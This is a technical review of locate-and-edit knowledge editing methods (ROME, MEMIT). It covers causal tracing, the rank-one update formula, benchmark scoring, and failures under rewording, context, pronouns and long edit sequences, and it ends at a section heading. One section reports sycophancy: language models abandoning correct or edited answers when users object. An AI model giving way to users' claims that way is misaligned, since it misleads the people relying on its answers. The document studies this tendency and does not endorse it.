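# Failure reports on locate-and-edit methods: how edited facts break under rewording and in long editing sequences

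## How locate-and-edit methods change a fact, and how success was first measured

Knowledge editing changes particular facts that a trained language model reproduces, without retraining the model. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and it learns many facts during training. For example, a GPT model continues "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". Some of what a model learns is false and some goes out of date, but retraining is too expensive to repeat for every correction. An edit is one requested change, written as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of), an old answer (Seattle) and a new answer (say, Paris).

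*Editing the Mind of Giants*, a 2024 survey by Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, sorts editing methods by whether they change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Some methods leave the weights alone and keep new facts in an external memory, in the prompt or in added components. Others change the weights, either by training a second network to predict the change (meta-learning) or by picking the weights that seem to store the fact and rewriting them by formula. Methods of this last kind are called locate-and-edit, or locate-then-edit. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), both from 2022, set the pattern for them. The survey also lists problems that arise after editing: new facts do not carry over to related questions, other facts change unintentionally, and the model's general abilities decline.

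### Choosing the layer

GPT-type models cut a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, has 48 layers, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, has 28. Each layer adds the outputs of two components to each token's vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. Inside the feed-forward network, one matrix expands the vector, a nonlinear function filters the result, and a second matrix, here called W, shrinks it back to the original length. ROME rewrites W in a single layer.

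Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to decide which layer to edit. They ran a factual prompt through the model and saved every internal vector. They then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved vector at one token and one layer, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. If restoring one vector brings back the answer, that vector must carry much of the relevant information.

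Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the normal run and 8.5% under noise. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost. This strong effect at the end of the subject's name was new, whereas an effect near the end of the prompt was expected because the model produces its answer there. Meng and colleagues then restored one component at a time over stretches of ten layers. At the subject's last token, restoring the feed-forward networks recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention recovered 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers take in the subject's name and output its stored properties, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the prompt. They placed ROME's edit near the centre of the effect, at layer 18 of GPT-2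 XL and layer 5 of GPT-J (counting from zero).

This pattern is an average, and some facts differ from it. In the traces, the decisive lookup for "Windows Media Player" occurred at "Windows", and the word "Electric" hardly mattered for "Mitsubishi Electric". ROME edits at the last token of the subject even in these cases.

### Key, value and the update

ROME treats W as an associative memory, a matrix that maps each of many key vectors to approximately the right value vector. The key k is the vector that enters W at the subject's last token. The value v is the vector that W should return for k after the edit.

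The vector at the subject's last token depends on all the text before it, so "Space Needle" produces a somewhat different key at the start of a document than after a paragraph about cooking. ROME therefore places short random texts, generated by the model itself, in front of the subject and averages the resulting keys. Meng and colleagues used twenty such prefixes, ten of five tokens and ten of ten tokens. Without prefixes, ROME's overall score on their main test fell from 89.2 to 86.1, while adding longer ones made almost no difference.

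Gradient descent finds the value by adjusting a vector that replaces the feed-forward output at the subject's last token. It runs for at most 20 steps, until the model gives the new answer a high probability. A second term in the objective penalizes changes in what the model predicts after "[subject] is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower after an edit that places it in Paris. The model's weights stay fixed during this optimization.

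What remains is to find a matrix that returns v for k and otherwise disturbs as little as possible. Let K hold the keys that W already serves and V their values, side by side as columns. If training has made W the best least-squares fit, then W satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. ROME asks for a new matrix Ŵ with the smallest possible squared error on the old pairs, under the condition that Ŵk = v exactly. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ, where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the equation for W and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ. The condition Ŵk = v then fixes Λ, and the update is

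ΔW = Ŵ − W = (v − Wk)(kᵀC⁻¹) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C is the uncentered covariance of the keys, a table of how strongly keys in general point in each direction and which directions tend to occur together. The keys that pretraining stored are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys collected at all kinds of tokens in Wikipedia articles. Multiplying C by a constant would not change the edit, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator. ΔW is called "rank-one" because it is one column times one row, so for any input the edit can move the output only along the direction v − Wk. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) reported in *Rebuilding ROME* that the released code deviated from the published formula in its use of averaged and unaveraged keys.

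### Overlap: who else receives the change

W does its work at every token of every text, and the update acts on all of them. For some other key k′, multiplying out gives

ΔW k′ = (v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction on the right is a number that measures how much k′ overlaps with k. It equals 1 when k′ = k. For any other key, it is the share of the edit's change that the key receives.

In a two-dimensional example where C is the identity matrix and k = (1, 0), the overlap is the first coordinate of k′. A paraphrase with key (0.6, 0.8) therefore receives 60% of the change, and an unrelated fact with key (0.1, 0.995) receives 10%.

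Whether 60% is enough depends on what the model does with the output. Suppose, in a toy model, that the first coordinate of W's output supports the old answer and the second supports the new one, and that W has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0). Before the edit, both k and the paraphrase's key return (1, 0), which supports only the old answer. With v = (0, 1), the change is (−1, 1), and after the edit the paraphrase returns (0.4, 0.6). The new answer wins, though by much less than on the edited prompt. A more distant paraphrase with key (0.4, 0.917) returns (0.46, 0.40), so the old answer still wins. The unrelated fact goes from (0.60, 0) to (0.50, 0.10), which leaves its answer unchanged but with a smaller margin. In a real model, the later layers are nonlinear and a threshold of this kind would not fall exactly at one half, but an edit can still miss a paraphrase whose key overlaps too little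 with k, or disturb an unrelated fact whose key overlaps with it.

C corrects for directions that keys share for reasons unrelated to the edit. Suppose the two coordinates are slightly correlated in ordinary text, with 0.1 in the off-diagonal cells of C. The overlap then becomes the first coordinate minus a tenth of the second. In this example, the correction reduces the unrelated fact's share from 10% to almost nothing, but the paraphrase's only from 60% to 52%.

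In these models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a rewording changes the key at the end of the subject's name only if it changes the name or the words before it. If only the words after the name change, the key stays the same, but the edit can still fail. The optimization fitted v to one phrasing of the relation, and later layers may process v differently when the phrasing changes.

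### From one fact to thousands

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to many facts at once. MEMIT drops the demand that every new key return exactly its new value, and instead minimizes the summed squared error over old and new pairs together. With the new keys as the columns of a matrix K₁ and the gaps between wanted and current outputs as the columns of R, the update to one matrix is

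ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is the covariance estimate multiplied by a weight λ, typically 15,000, which sets how much the old associations count relative to the new ones. In the MEMIT experiments, raising λ protected other facts but made the edits less successful. For a single edit in a single layer, where k is the edit's own key, the formula gives another key k′ the share (kᵀC₀⁻¹k′) / (1 + kᵀC₀⁻¹k) of the change. Even k receives slightly less than the whole change, because the formula balances the new association against the old ones.

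MEMIT also spreads its changes over a range of layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, it first finds the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to move the current vector one sixth of the way to that target. Because this edit alters the input to every later layer, MEMIT recomputes the model's internal vectors before editing layer 4 to cover a fifth of the remaining distance. It continues this way until layer 8 covers the rest. Spreading the changes is meant to make the edit more robust, since several small changes should do less harm than one large one. In the paper's own comparison, using more layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity.

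An editor can be used in three ways, and results from one give little evidence about another. Single editing applies one edit to a fresh model, measures the outcome and restores the original weights before the next test. Batch editing puts many edits into one update. Sequential editing applies many updates one after another to the same model. A batch update includes all its new keys in the term K₁K₁ᵀ, so it accounts for their overlaps in one calculation. In a sequence, each update starts from the matrix left by the previous ones, and ROME's C gives the keys of earlier edits no special protection.

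A batch method can also edit one fact at a time. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used MEMIT this way to edit 2,000 facts in sequence in GPT-J.

### The test sets and the measures

An edit should work on the prompt used for editing, also work on other wordings of that prompt, and leave the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged. Hsueh and colleagues call these properties reliability, generalization and locality. The ROME and MEMIT papers measured them on two test sets.

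zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is a set of questions with answers, older than either method. The ROME paper used 10,000 of its records, each with a factual statement, a paraphrase of it and one unrelated fact. Success here means that the right answer is the model's top prediction. The edits insert true information, and the unrelated fact is a random draw from the rest of the set. Meng and colleagues noted themselves that this makes a blunt test of damage, because an edit is far more likely to spill over onto similar subjects than onto random ones. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before editing and 24.2% after ROME. Most of the editors in the comparison stayed within about a point of that figure.

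They built CounterFact to be a harder test. Each of its 21,919 records gives a false statement for the edit to insert. They reasoned that a model may already be close to giving a true answer, whereas a false one starts out improbable. In one record, the edit changes the answer for Percy Snow, an American football player, from "linebacker" to "goaltender". Each record comes with two paraphrase prompts, ten neighborhood prompts about other subjects that share the old answer (in this case other linebackers), and prompts for longer generated text. The neighbors are deliberately similar to the edited subject. Similar subjects should have similar keys, so by the overlap formula the edit should affect them more than it would a random fact.

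CounterFact scores an edit by comparing two probabilities:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the exact prompt used for editing.
- The paraphrase score, also called generalization, is the same share on the reworded prompts.
- Locality, which the papers call specificity or neighborhood score, is the share of neighborhood prompts on which the old answer, still correct for those subjects, remains more probable than the new one.

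The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Two secondary measures apply to longer text. One measures how closely the model's writing about the subject resembles reference texts that fit the new answer, and the other measures how repetitive that writing is.

Later critics stressed that comparing two candidates is a lenient test, because the new answer can be more probable than the old one and still not be what the model would write. Even before editing, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer in 22.2% of cases, so the baseline score is not zero. Many of the paraphrases put an unrelated sentence before the question, which changes the key in much the same way as the random prefixes that ROME averages over. All the paraphrases keep the subject's exact name. A method could therefore do well on them and still fail under other kinds of changes.

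### What the first papers reported

Single edits scored close to perfect on CounterFact. The table compares these scores, as percentages, with the MEMIT paper's results for 10,000 edits.

| Model and method | Mode | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | – | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | single, 7,500 records | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | – | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
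| GPT-J, ROME | single, 2,000 records | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME | sequential, 10,000 edits | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | batch, 10,000 edits | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights), MEMIT | batch, 10,000 edits | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

ROME's advantage over its rivals was that it combined high efficacy with good paraphrase and locality scores. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model briefly on the new statement, also reached 100% efficacy on GPT-J, but locality fell to 10.3%. Fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight may move kept locality at 78.6%, but its paraphrase score was only 47.9%. On zsRE, ROME had an efficacy of 99.8%, and only editors trained specifically on that data beat it on paraphrases.

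The same paper also reports weaknesses that are not visible in its headline success rates. Besides counting how often the new answer beat the old one, Meng and colleagues measured the margin. On GPT-2 XL the average lead was 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and 62.7 on paraphrases; on GPT-J it was 99.4 and 74.1. The edits carried over to paraphrases but were weaker there, roughly as partial overlap would predict. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning, over 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, and somewhat less likely to rate it as more fluent. Individual samples showed what the paper calls essence drift. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

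MEMIT's results made editing at scale look feasible. After 10,000 zsRE edits in GPT-J, it reached an efficacy of 96.7% and a paraphrase score of 89.7%, while accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before. In a small demonstration outside the test sets, Meng and colleagues taught GPT-J the constellations of 289 stars in one update, raising its accuracy from 53% to 86%. Locality fell more on CounterFact, by about ten points from the unedited model's 83.5%, compared with about four for a single ROME edit. MEMIT was also weaker than ROME on paraphrases when there were few edits, which Meng and colleagues attribute to MEMIT relaxing the exact constraint in ROME's formula.

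ROME serves as a baseline in these experiments, with facts edited one after another. It held up until about 10 edits and was clearly degrading by 32. After 10,000 edits, all three of its CounterFact scores were about 50%, as one would expect of a model that no longer has a systematic preference between the two answers. On zsRE, its accuracy on unrelated facts dropped to 0.9%. The paper reports these failures mainly to show MEMIT's strength by comparison. However, MEMIT received all 10,000 facts in one batch, so the two differed in how the edits were applied as well as in method. The experiment therefore doesn't show how MEMIT would have performed in a sequence of the same length.

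### Limits stated at the outset

Meng and colleagues described ROME, which edits one fact at a time, as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge. They did not intend it as a practical method for updating models on a large scale, so some of the later criticism concerns abilities they never claimed for it.

They also stated that edited associations work in only one direction. A model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. This is because the key belongs to the subject, and a prompt that starts from Seattle produces a different key. MEMIT has the same restriction. Meng and colleagues added that MEMIT does not cover symmetric relations, spatial or temporal reasoning, mathematics or procedural knowledge, and that some relations, such as which sport an athlete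 plays, were hard to edit with every method they tried. The ROME paper warned that an edited model will produce plausible new statements related to the inserted fact, with no evidence for them.

### Does the fact sit where the edit goes?

The ROME paper used its editing results to support its tracing results. Edits generalized best at middle layers and at the subject's last token, where tracing had shown the strongest effects, which seemed to confirm that the facts are stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this agreement holds for individual facts. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should succeed best at the layers where tracing finds that fact.

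They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and then edited it with ROME at nine different layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the range of layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, some in the first three layers and others around layers 16 to 20. They measured success as the gain in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible gain. The correlation between the tracing effect and success was slightly negative (−0.13) at ROME's standard layer and near zero at most other layers. In a regression over all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

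The tenth of a point is hard to interpret because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation to explain once the regression accounts for the layer. The paraphrase score varies more, so it is a better check. The layer explained 27.9% of the variance in that score, and the tracing effect added only 2.4 points. The result also held for the zsRE questions, GPT-2 XL, a different way of localizing facts, and the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Hase and colleagues then changed the task, for example to erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, a task modelled on causal tracing, but even then it added only about 3 points. Their experiments cover short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights.

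The finding undermines the inference from "an edit works here" to "the fact is stored here", and with it part of the rationale behind the name locate-and-edit. Causal tracing still describes where information about the subject travels during a prediction. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the role of the subject's last token, and ROME does perform better on average when it edits there. The choice of layer also still matters. The MEMIT paper found edits in late feed-forward layers considerably worse, and Hase and colleagues recommend early to middle layers. But the trace of an individual fact gives almost no guidance on which layer to edit, so researchers have to find a good one by trying edits at different layers.

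They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others. If this is right, an edit can change the model's answer without removing the old fact. The weights that produced the old answer may still be intact elsewhere in the model, and the edit may outweigh them only when the prompt's key overlaps enough with the edited key.

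## Rewording the question: the robustness tests of Ma and colleagues

CounterFact's paraphrases stay close to the sentence used for editing, so they reveal little about how edits hold up under real users' questions. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) made one edit at a time, then asked for the edited fact in wording increasingly different from that sentence. Their main model was Llama 2 7B chat, a conversational model with 7 billion weights. They edited 2,000 records each from CounterFact and zsRE, using ROME, MEMIT and four other methods.

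Their scoring was also stricter than that of the first papers. The edited model generated its answer freely, and the edit counted as a success if the new answer appeared in the first sentence. They separately measured reversion, which is how often the old answer appeared. This measure ignored text after phrases such as "instead of" or "not", so "Russian, not Persian" would not count as a reversion to Persian.

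### How the questions varied

In one of their examples, the edit changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary from Persian to Russian. The direct prompt, which is also the one used for editing, is "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is". The variations were as follows:

- An equivalent prompt is one of the test set's own paraphrases, here "An addition was constructed in 1917. Dehkhoda Dictionary was written in".
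- In a fill-in-the-blank prompt, another language model has expanded the statement into a longer sentence, with a gap where the answer belongs. One solved example about a guitarist comes first.
- Related context is a passage of about 300 words from the subject's Wikipedia article, with the old answer deleted, placed before the question.
- Noisy context adds the article of a random other subject in front of that passage, in this case a president of the Philippines.
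- A simulated dialogue presents the article's content as three to five turns of conversation between a user and an assistant. A noisy dialogue also contains an unrelated exchange, for example about booking a hotel.
- A pronoun can replace the subject's name in the question, as in "The language of it is". The name then occurs only in the context.
- Under doubt, the prompt states the edited fact and a user objects to it.

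The four kinds of context each came with three kinds of question: the direct prompt, the fill-in-the-blank sentence and the pronoun.

### Results on CounterFact

The table gives results for the 7B model. Each cell lists the percentage of cases with the new answer, then the percentage with the old one. The IKE method puts the new fact in the prompt.

| Prompt | ROME | MEMIT | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|
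| Direct | 99.9 / – | 99.9 / – | 99.7 / – |
| Equivalent | 74.7 / 2.2 | 78.2 / 2.0 | 98.0 / 1.3 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 66.7 / 8.1 | 73.4 / 5.5 | 97.8 / 16.8 |
| Related context, direct | 55.7 / 26.3 | 81.2 / 14.5 | 93.2 / 8.2 |
| Related context, pronoun | 21.3 / 34.9 | 39.6 / 27.3 | 83.5 / 8.7 |
| Noisy context, direct | 51.7 / 20.8 | 79.9 / 12.0 | 98.3 / 5.0 |
| Simulated dialogue, direct | 56.7 / 20.0 | 81.6 / 9.7 | 93.6 / 7.4 |
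| Noisy dialogue, direct | 58.1 / 18.0 | 80.5 / 8.3 | 93.4 / 6.7 |
| Doubt | 16.9 / 40.7 | 24.2 / 33.9 | 1.3 / 49.3 |

ROME's 74.7% on equivalent prompts is far below the 99.1% it reached on CounterFact paraphrases in GPT-J. Much of this gap probably comes from the scoring. When Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, tested ROME on GPT-2 XL and required the model to produce the new answer, it scored 73.7% on paraphrases, compared with 96.4% under the ROME paper's more lenient scoring.

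Scoring cannot explain the further drop when an article precedes the direct prompt, because the question and the scoring are unchanged. The likely cause is a shift in the key, since a 300-word article may move it well outside the range covered by ROME's prefixes of at most ten tokens. Adding an irrelevant article to the related one made little further difference.

Pronouns caused larger losses. The subject's name still appears in the article, so the edit can take effect there, but the model then has to link the pronoun to the name and carry the edited answer across the text in between.

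MEMIT did better than ROME on 14 of the 15 varied prompts. Meng and colleagues had found the opposite ranking when there were few edits, with ROME more robust to rephrasing. On the 13B version of Llama 2, however, MEMIT succeeded on only 85.8% of direct prompts and did worse than ROME on equivalent ones (60.7% against 73.0%), so neither method is consistently better.

Context reduced editing success more on zsRE. With related context, success on the direct prompt fell from 95.9% to 20.9% for ROME and from 92.5% to 40.3% for MEMIT.

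### Does the old answer come back from memory?

The two percentages need not add up to 100%, because an output can contain both answers, as in some of IKE's results on fill-in-the-blank prompts (97.8% and 16.8%), or neither. On prompts with related context and a pronoun, models edited with ROME gave neither answer in at least 44% of cases, so a failed edit often leaves the model with some third answer.

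Ma and colleagues observed that reversion rises as success falls, particularly after long related contexts. They concluded that the edit suppresses the memory of the old answer without erasing it. They also tested KN (knowledge neurons), an older locate-and-edit method that can serve as a rough baseline. It succeeded on only 2.3% of direct prompts, so its results should resemble those of an unedited model. With related context and the direct prompt, KN's models gave the old answer in 50.8% of cases, ROME's in 26.3% and MEMIT's in 14.5%. On equivalent prompts without context, the figures were 32.8%, 2.2% and 2.0%. Adding the related context brought back the old answer in many cases where the edit had suppressed it.

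This fits the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that an edit overrides information that remains elsewhere in the model. But the passage on the Dehkhoda Dictionary names Tehran University Press as its publisher, so a model could also infer "Persian" from the passage without any stored fact about the dictionary's language. Later experiments varied the preceding text with tighter controls.

### Putting the new fact in the prompt

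IKE (in-context knowledge editing) changes no weights and instead puts the new fact in the prompt with worked examples chosen for their similarity to the edit. These tests used 16 examples. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds: "copy" examples repeat a new fact, "update" examples rephrase it, and "retain" examples show a similar fact that should not change. In a CounterFact record discussed in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a copy example is that Andrey Malakhov speaks French, and an update example is that he is a native speaker of French.

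On CounterFact, IKE stayed above 74% on every variation except doubt. The comparison with ROME is somewhat uneven because IKE puts the new fact in the model's prompt, while a model edited with ROME has to recall it. Ma and colleagues also point out that IKE depends on its examples, and that in practice it may be unclear which edit a user's question concerns.

As a second comparison, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer on each new answer for 25 steps. Like locate-and-edit methods, this stores the fact in the weights. Over 1,000 CounterFact edits, it scored 70.5% on equivalent prompts, about the same as ROME, but 90.6% with related context and 85.7% when a pronoun replaced the name. Storing a new fact in the weights therefore does not inevitably cause weakness in long contexts. Ma and colleagues did not report how this fine-tuning affected other facts.

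### Yielding to doubt

When prompts cast doubt on the edited facts, IKE fell to 1.3%, lower than ROME and MEMIT. The fine-tuned models fell to 7.1%, and SERAC, which keeps edits in an external memory, fell to 9.0%. Since all these methods fail, rewriting matrices cannot be the main cause of the failures.

The wording of the test partly explains the result. Ma and colleagues used two doubt prompts and reported one figure for both. In the first, the user insists that the answer is clearly something else and tells the model to rethink. In the second, the user says the old answer is correct and asks "Am I right?" This is followed by a ready-made reply in which the model agrees and apologizes, and then by another request for the answer. The second prompt therefore tests whether the model reverses a concession that the researchers wrote for it.

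Language models also tend to yield to objections, a tendency known as sycophancy. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), earlier research found that models, including frontier systems, revise their answers when users challenge them. A common explanation is that models are trained on human preferences, and people give higher ratings to responses that agree with them. The paper proposes a broader cause, which is that models use whatever information the prompt contains and give the user's claim too much weight. In its experiments, models adopted a wrong suggestion more often when the prompt described its source as more accurate.

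Results from models without chat training fit the broader cause better, because GPT-J and GPT-2 XL lost most of their edits when prompts expressed doubt, even though neither had been trained to please users. Ma and colleagues repeated some of their tests on GPT-J, using facts that really changed between 2021 and 2023. When prompts expressed doubt, 46.3% of ROME's edits held, compared with 42.7% of MEMIT's and 2.1% of IKE's. Scialanga and colleagues ran the two doubt prompts separately on 150 CounterFact edits. In GPT-2 XL, 33.3% of ROME's edits held under the first prompt and 14.0% under the second; in Llama 2 7B, the figures were 1.3% and 23.3%.

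Robustness depends heavily on the model. On Llama 2 13B chat, 44.8% of ROME's CounterFact edits and 58.7% of MEMIT's held up under doubt, more than twice the rates on the 7B model. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, used edits to correct real errors and then challenged the corrected answers for up to ten turns, with objections such as "Your answer to the original question is wrong." On Llama 2 7B chat, every method's score dropped sharply. On two other chat models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the scores of ROME and MEMIT stayed high and almost constant, while a plain in-context method was much less robust.

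On this evidence, whether an edited model gives in to an objection depends mostly on the model and the wording of the objection. How much the edit adds is unknown, because none of these studies applied the same objections to a large set of facts that the unedited model already knew. Ma and colleagues show a single case in which the unedited model kept its correct answer. The right behavior on CounterFact is also unclear, because the edited facts there are false and the user who objects is right.

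Scialanga and colleagues' own method, SAKE, held in 92.0% to 98.7% of cases. It leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's last internal vector whenever a prompt seems to concern an edited fact. Because this adjustment comes just before the answer, an objection earlier in the prompt, justified or not, is unlikely to change the result.

### Partial repairs

Ma and colleagues tested several repairs to ROME on 1,000 CounterFact edits. In one, they added longer related and unrelated passages and dialogues to the prefixes over which ROME averages its key. Success with related context rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, which supports the view that a shifted key causes much of the failure. Success on prompts with a pronoun rose only from 21.0% to 29.0%, and success on prompts expressing doubt fell slightly.

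Another repair had the model identify which fact the prompt asked for before answering. This raised ROME's success on doubt prompts from 16.9% to 75.5%, but the instructions included a doubt prompt as a worked example, so the model had already seen the test format. On fill-in-the-blank prompts, success fell from 67.0% to 41.7%. When a separate language model did the first step, success improved on all the varied prompts and reached 67.0% on prompts with a pronoun. The edited model had evidently retained many facts that it failed to retrieve when the question was hard to parse.

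### Conversations about an edited fact

Ma and colleagues also tested edited facts in free conversation. They took 50 false facts that they had successfully inserted into Llama 2 7B chat with MEMIT, and had GPT-4 play the user for up to five rounds. They instructed GPT-4 to check first that the model gave the new answer, then to ask about related matters, and finally to ask whether the old or the new answer was right. Human annotators read the transcripts.

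In 38% of the conversations, the model first gave the new answer and then returned to the old one. In another 22%, it retracted its answer and ended with neither. For example, after an edit that made Richard Dawkins the author of the novel *Misery*, the model generated text that described Dawkins as a biologist and then contradicted its earlier answer about the book.

The annotators found obvious hallucinations in 78% of the conversations. In one, the model claimed that the United Kingdom borders China. In 16%, the model said that a real person or thing, such as the actress Ellie Kemper, was fictional. Only 8% of the conversations had neither confusion nor hallucination.

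These percentages are rough. With 50 conversations, the 38% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and GPT-4 was instructed to look for confusion, unlike ordinary users. The hallucination figure is harder to interpret, because a model of this size also invents things when unedited, and Ma and colleagues don't report how often. The cases where the model went back to the old answer are stronger evidence, since it had given the new answer at the start of each of these conversations. They suggest that an edit can fail without the explicit objections used in the doubt test, but the questions may have helped to prompt the old answer. In the example given to GPT-4, an edit changes Jordan from a basketball player to a baseball player, yet one suggested question mentions "the king of basketball" and the closing question names both sports.

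### Popular facts

To test whether some facts are harder to edit than others, Ma and colleagues also measured the popularity of facts in three ways. Frequency is the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page in a month. Connection is the number of links the subject has in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Co-occurrence is the number of two-step paths in Wikidata between the subject and the answer.

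They then grouped CounterFact edits by each measure. As popularity rose, success declined slightly on direct prompts and much more on paraphrases. For the most popular facts, ROME's success was below its average by about 14 points on frequency, 21 on connection and 9 on co-occurrence. MEMIT's gaps were about 11, 13 and 7 points.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) reports a related pattern for facts that follow logically from an edit. These facts were harder to change for popular entities than for random ones, but facts that should stay the same were better preserved for popular ones.

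Ma and colleagues suggest that a weakly remembered fact is easier to edit. Popularity correlated with better recall in the unedited model, but the rank correlation was only about 0.1 to 0.3 for most relations, so strength of memory may be only part of the reason.

The finding matters because the standard test sets contain mostly obscure subjects. Many of the entities in CounterFact and zsRE get 100 to 1,000 page views a month, while those in two widely used question-answering sets more often get 10,000 to 100,000. Before editing, Llama 2 7B chat completed only 31.8% of the CounterFact prompts with the original answer, and 57.0% when the prompt included solved examples. So in many records the edit did not have to replace an answer the model reliably gave, and the published success rates probably overstate how well editing works on the facts people ask about most.

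### From questions to sentences

zsRE has a further weakness as a test, because both its editing prompts and its paraphrases are questions. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli checked whether a fact edited as a question also appears when the model completes a sentence. In about 70% of cases where the edit had succeeded on the question, it did not.

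In one example, ROME edited GPT-2 XL to answer "1904" when asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth, but the edited model continued the opening "Martha Neumark was born on" with "April 15, 1869, in New York City". In another example, the edited model named Harvard when asked for Herb Pomeroy's college, but wrote that he had attended Oxford when it completed a sentence. The subject's name is the same in both formats, but the surrounding words differ, which can change both the key and the later processing of the value.

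Gupta and colleagues concluded that such edits teach the model to answer a question but not to use the fact when generating ordinary text. They used CounterFact for the rest of their experiments. They do not say how many facts they checked, and their models had no chat training, so part of the problem could be unfamiliarity with the question format. But Ma and colleagues found a similar failure rate in a chat model. When they turned zsRE questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences, ROME's edits succeeded in 35.1% of cases and MEMIT's in 37.5%.

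## Renaming the subject, swapping synonyms and reversing the sentence

Apart from the pronoun tests, the rewordings in the previous section kept the subject's name. A user may also call the subject something else, use a synonym, or ask for the fact in reverse. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of changing the name. In their example, an edit that moves Slovenia from Europe to Antarctica often fails when the prompt says "Republic of Slovenia".

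### What a key would have to satisfy

Unlike a database, which returns an entry only for its exact key, the matrix W responds to any key with a blend of its stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the input. An edit adds one more value to this blend and leaves the older ones in place, which is consistent with what Hase and colleagues suggested.

How much of the new value a key retrieves depends on kᵀC⁻¹k′, the numerator of the overlap formula. Yan and colleagues call it whitened similarity and derive two bounds on it. For every key kₛ that stands for the same subject under another name or in another context, they require

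kₛᵀC⁻¹k ≥ (ε₁ + ε₂) / (a‖v‖)

and for every unrelated key kₒ,

|kₒᵀC⁻¹k| ≤ ε₃ / (b‖v‖)

Here ε₁ is the old answer's lead before the edit, ε₂ is the lead the new answer should have afterwards, and ε₃ is the lead of the unrelated fact's own answer over the new answer. Each lead is a difference in logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The constants a and b measure how strongly the edited output can move those scores, and ‖v‖ is the length of the new value.

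The length ‖v‖ appears in both denominators, so a longer value makes it easier to reach other names for the subject but lowers the limit for unrelated keys by the same factor. In the toy model from the first section, the edit changed the output by (−1, 1), and a paraphrase with 40% overlap kept the old answer. Doubling the change to (−2, 2) would give that paraphrase an output of (0.06, 0.80), so the new answer would replace the old one. But an unrelated fact with key (0.3, 0.954) would go from (0.48, 0.30) to (0.18, 0.60) and lose its correct answer. No choice of value solves this if the other names for a subject lie as far from the edited key as unrelated subjects do.

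The derivation assumes that the edited output reaches the prediction through a single attention layer, but in a real model it passes through many more layers. The lower bound is also stronger than the upper bound. Under the paper's assumptions, an edit must fail on a name that falls below the lower bound, but an unrelated key above the upper bound may still produce its original answer.

### How far real keys move

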